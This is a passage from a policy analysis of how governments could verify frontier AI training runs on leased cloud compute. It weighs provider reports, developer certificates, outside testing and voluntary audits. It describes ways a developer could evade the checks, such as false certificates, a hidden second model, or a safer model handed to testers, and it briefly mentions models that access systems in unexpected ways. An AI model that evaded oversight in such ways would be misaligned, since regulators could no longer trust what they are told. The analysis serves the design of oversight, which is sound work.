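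In the United States, Congress would probably have to authorise the provider's half of the report because of the Stored Communications Act. Some states already have a version of the developer's half. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer in the invented case could say that the law did not cover its model, and California would have no provider's report to check this against.

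### The developer sends a notice or signs a certificate

In 2024, BSA suggested a much lighter arrangement in which foreign customers with access to more than a set amount of compute would notify the US government themselves, and the provider would only check that they had done so. The provider would disclose nothing about its customer, which avoids the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. BSA also wanted governments to agree that developers would report compute to their home governments, which would share the figures with each other. Allies might object less to this than to American cloud companies reporting on their developers, but it would work only between governments that trust each other.

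The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed that providers could rely on a customer's own certificate about whether its model met the conditions for a report. It cited as a precedent a US rule on television captions, which lets distributors rely on certificates from programme makers. Distributors are not responsible for a false certificate unless they knew or should have known it was false. The comparison is not very reassuring, because viewers can see that captions are missing and complain, while almost nobody outside a developer can see that a training run was larger than the developer said.

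In the invented case, what the developer and provider had to do would depend on the rule's wording. If the duty applied to anyone with access to more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as BSA's wording suggests, the lease would trigger it. The developer would send its notice, and the provider would confirm that the notice existed. If the duty depended on the size of the model, the developer could certify that its model was below the threshold, and the provider would have nothing more to do. Either way, nobody would compare the two compute figures or examine the safeguards.

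A "should have known" exception like the one for captions would help with cruder lies. If a customer certified that it was not training AI while thousands of its chips ran for months in a pattern typical of training, a provider with good telemetry would have reason to doubt the certificate. But a provider that collected no telemetry would have a better excuse, so the rule would also have to specify what providers must measure.

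This design puts very little burden on providers and gives customers hardly any reason to move abroad. A developer that lies in a notice has lied directly to the government, so the blame rightly falls on the developer. The notices would give a government a useful list of honest developers but would be a poor way to find dishonest ones.

### Outsiders examine the model

To find weak safeguards, someone has to use the model and try to get past them. In the hypothetical case, an auditor or government tester could do this in a day, regardless of what the developer had written about the safeguards.

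The government would use the provider's records to find leases large enough for a covered training run and check whether each had a declared model. The lease in the invented case has one, so this search would not flag it. The testers would also examine only the declared model. If the developer had trained a second one on the same chips, the government could discover it only by accounting for the remaining compute, and there may be little of that. A second model of 10²⁵ FLOP would raise the required utilisation from 53% to 60%.

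The developer could also deceive the testers, for example by giving them a safer model than the one it serves to the public. Attestation can reduce that risk. Even if the developer is honest, a single examination may happen too early to find dangerous capabilities. Feldgoise and Dohmen point out that a model may show no worrying capabilities after one round of training but acquire them by the last, and that some capabilities are discovered only after extensive adversarial testing or after release. Testers would therefore have to test the model again after major changes.

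Of the four designs, this one exposes the most commercial secrets, and it depends on skilled testers, who are in short supply. Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Their own group's careers illustrate how small the field is. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but a tester may end up examining the work of a former or future employer.

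### Audits and government testing by December 2026

The main American commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that asks for four layers of safety controls and sets no penalties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the approach self-regulatory. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute providers, did not, although Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to it.

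On 3 December the government and the six companies agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

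It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the internal controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That concerns models that act outside their instructions, whereas the safeguards in the invented case are meant to stop people from misusing a model. An auditor might not test those safeguards unless the contract required it. ITHome reported in Chinese that the companies and the government had not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it.

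Government testing in the United States is also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework in which federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that the order encourages developers to give certain operators of critical infrastructure early access, and that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days rather than 30. A month should be enough to find safeguards that fail in a day, but it leaves much less time to spare for finding rare failures or measuring what a model can do with days of effort on each task.

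Outsiders can't judge how thorough these tests are, because the government has kept the framework confidential. In September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). UC Today's *The New Standard* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have backed government-led tests, so Microsoft's absence from the Accord does not mean it rejects outside examination. A draft federal bill from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a subtitle on independent verification, which could make some of these voluntary checks mandatory.

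The European Union's AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer in the invented case declared eight times that threshold, so these duties would apply whatever figure the provider reported. The Commission would still start with the developer's own account of its safeguards, but it could then use its power to evaluate the model.

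### When the provider has a stake in the answer

Every design relies to some extent on what the provider reports, and many providers have a stake in what they report. Where the provider and the developer belong to the same company, as at Google, Meta and SpaceX, the company would be checking itself.

Other providers have invested in their customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment supplied capital and supercomputers (Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*). Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining such relationships. An investor loses money if a regulator delays its customer's model. But Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, so they could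 benefit from a delay too.

A provider may also depend on one customer for its income. CoreWeave disclosed in its 2025 IPO prospectus that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue. Anthropic's compute deals are large enough to matter to any supplier. A provider in this position would hesitate to tell a government that its main customer's declaration looked wrong.

These conflicts matter less for figures such as chip-hours, which a provider would have difficulty misreporting because the customer has a copy of the invoice and the provider's accountants check its revenue. The provider has much more freedom when it judges whether a gap is suspicious or a safeguard is adequate. That is a good reason to collect figures from providers and leave those judgements to someone else.

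Microsoft and OpenAI tried a different arrangement, in which the provider took part in safety reviews by contract. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described when it reported its safety policies to the British government. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in other products. Their teams prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of deliberate attacks on the model. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

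This board let Microsoft learn about the safeguards of a model that OpenAI had trained on Microsoft's machines, which it could not have done from telemetry. A similar board might well have found the weak safeguards in the invented case. But Microsoft had this access because it was OpenAI's partner and wanted to sell products built on the models, and a company that only rents out chips would not normally get it.

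The arrangement also failed at least once, and the provider seems to have been responsible. According to an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same incident when testifying in Musk's lawsuit against the company. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to set a strong precedent for more powerful models.

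Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 can still be true if the review came after the test in India. The incident suggests that access to a model's safety documents does not make a provider a neutral inspector. Microsoft had a product to launch, and the board apparently could not stop it. An outside member with the power to inform a regulator might have made the review harder to ignore.

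Microsoft also tests models that it offers to its customers. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, carried out 67 operations in 2024 and covered every major model added to the Azure OpenAI Service. A provider that sells access to a model under its own name has good reason to test it, because customers will blame the provider for failures. A provider could also require similar tests in the lease for a large cluster, but it might lose customers as a result.
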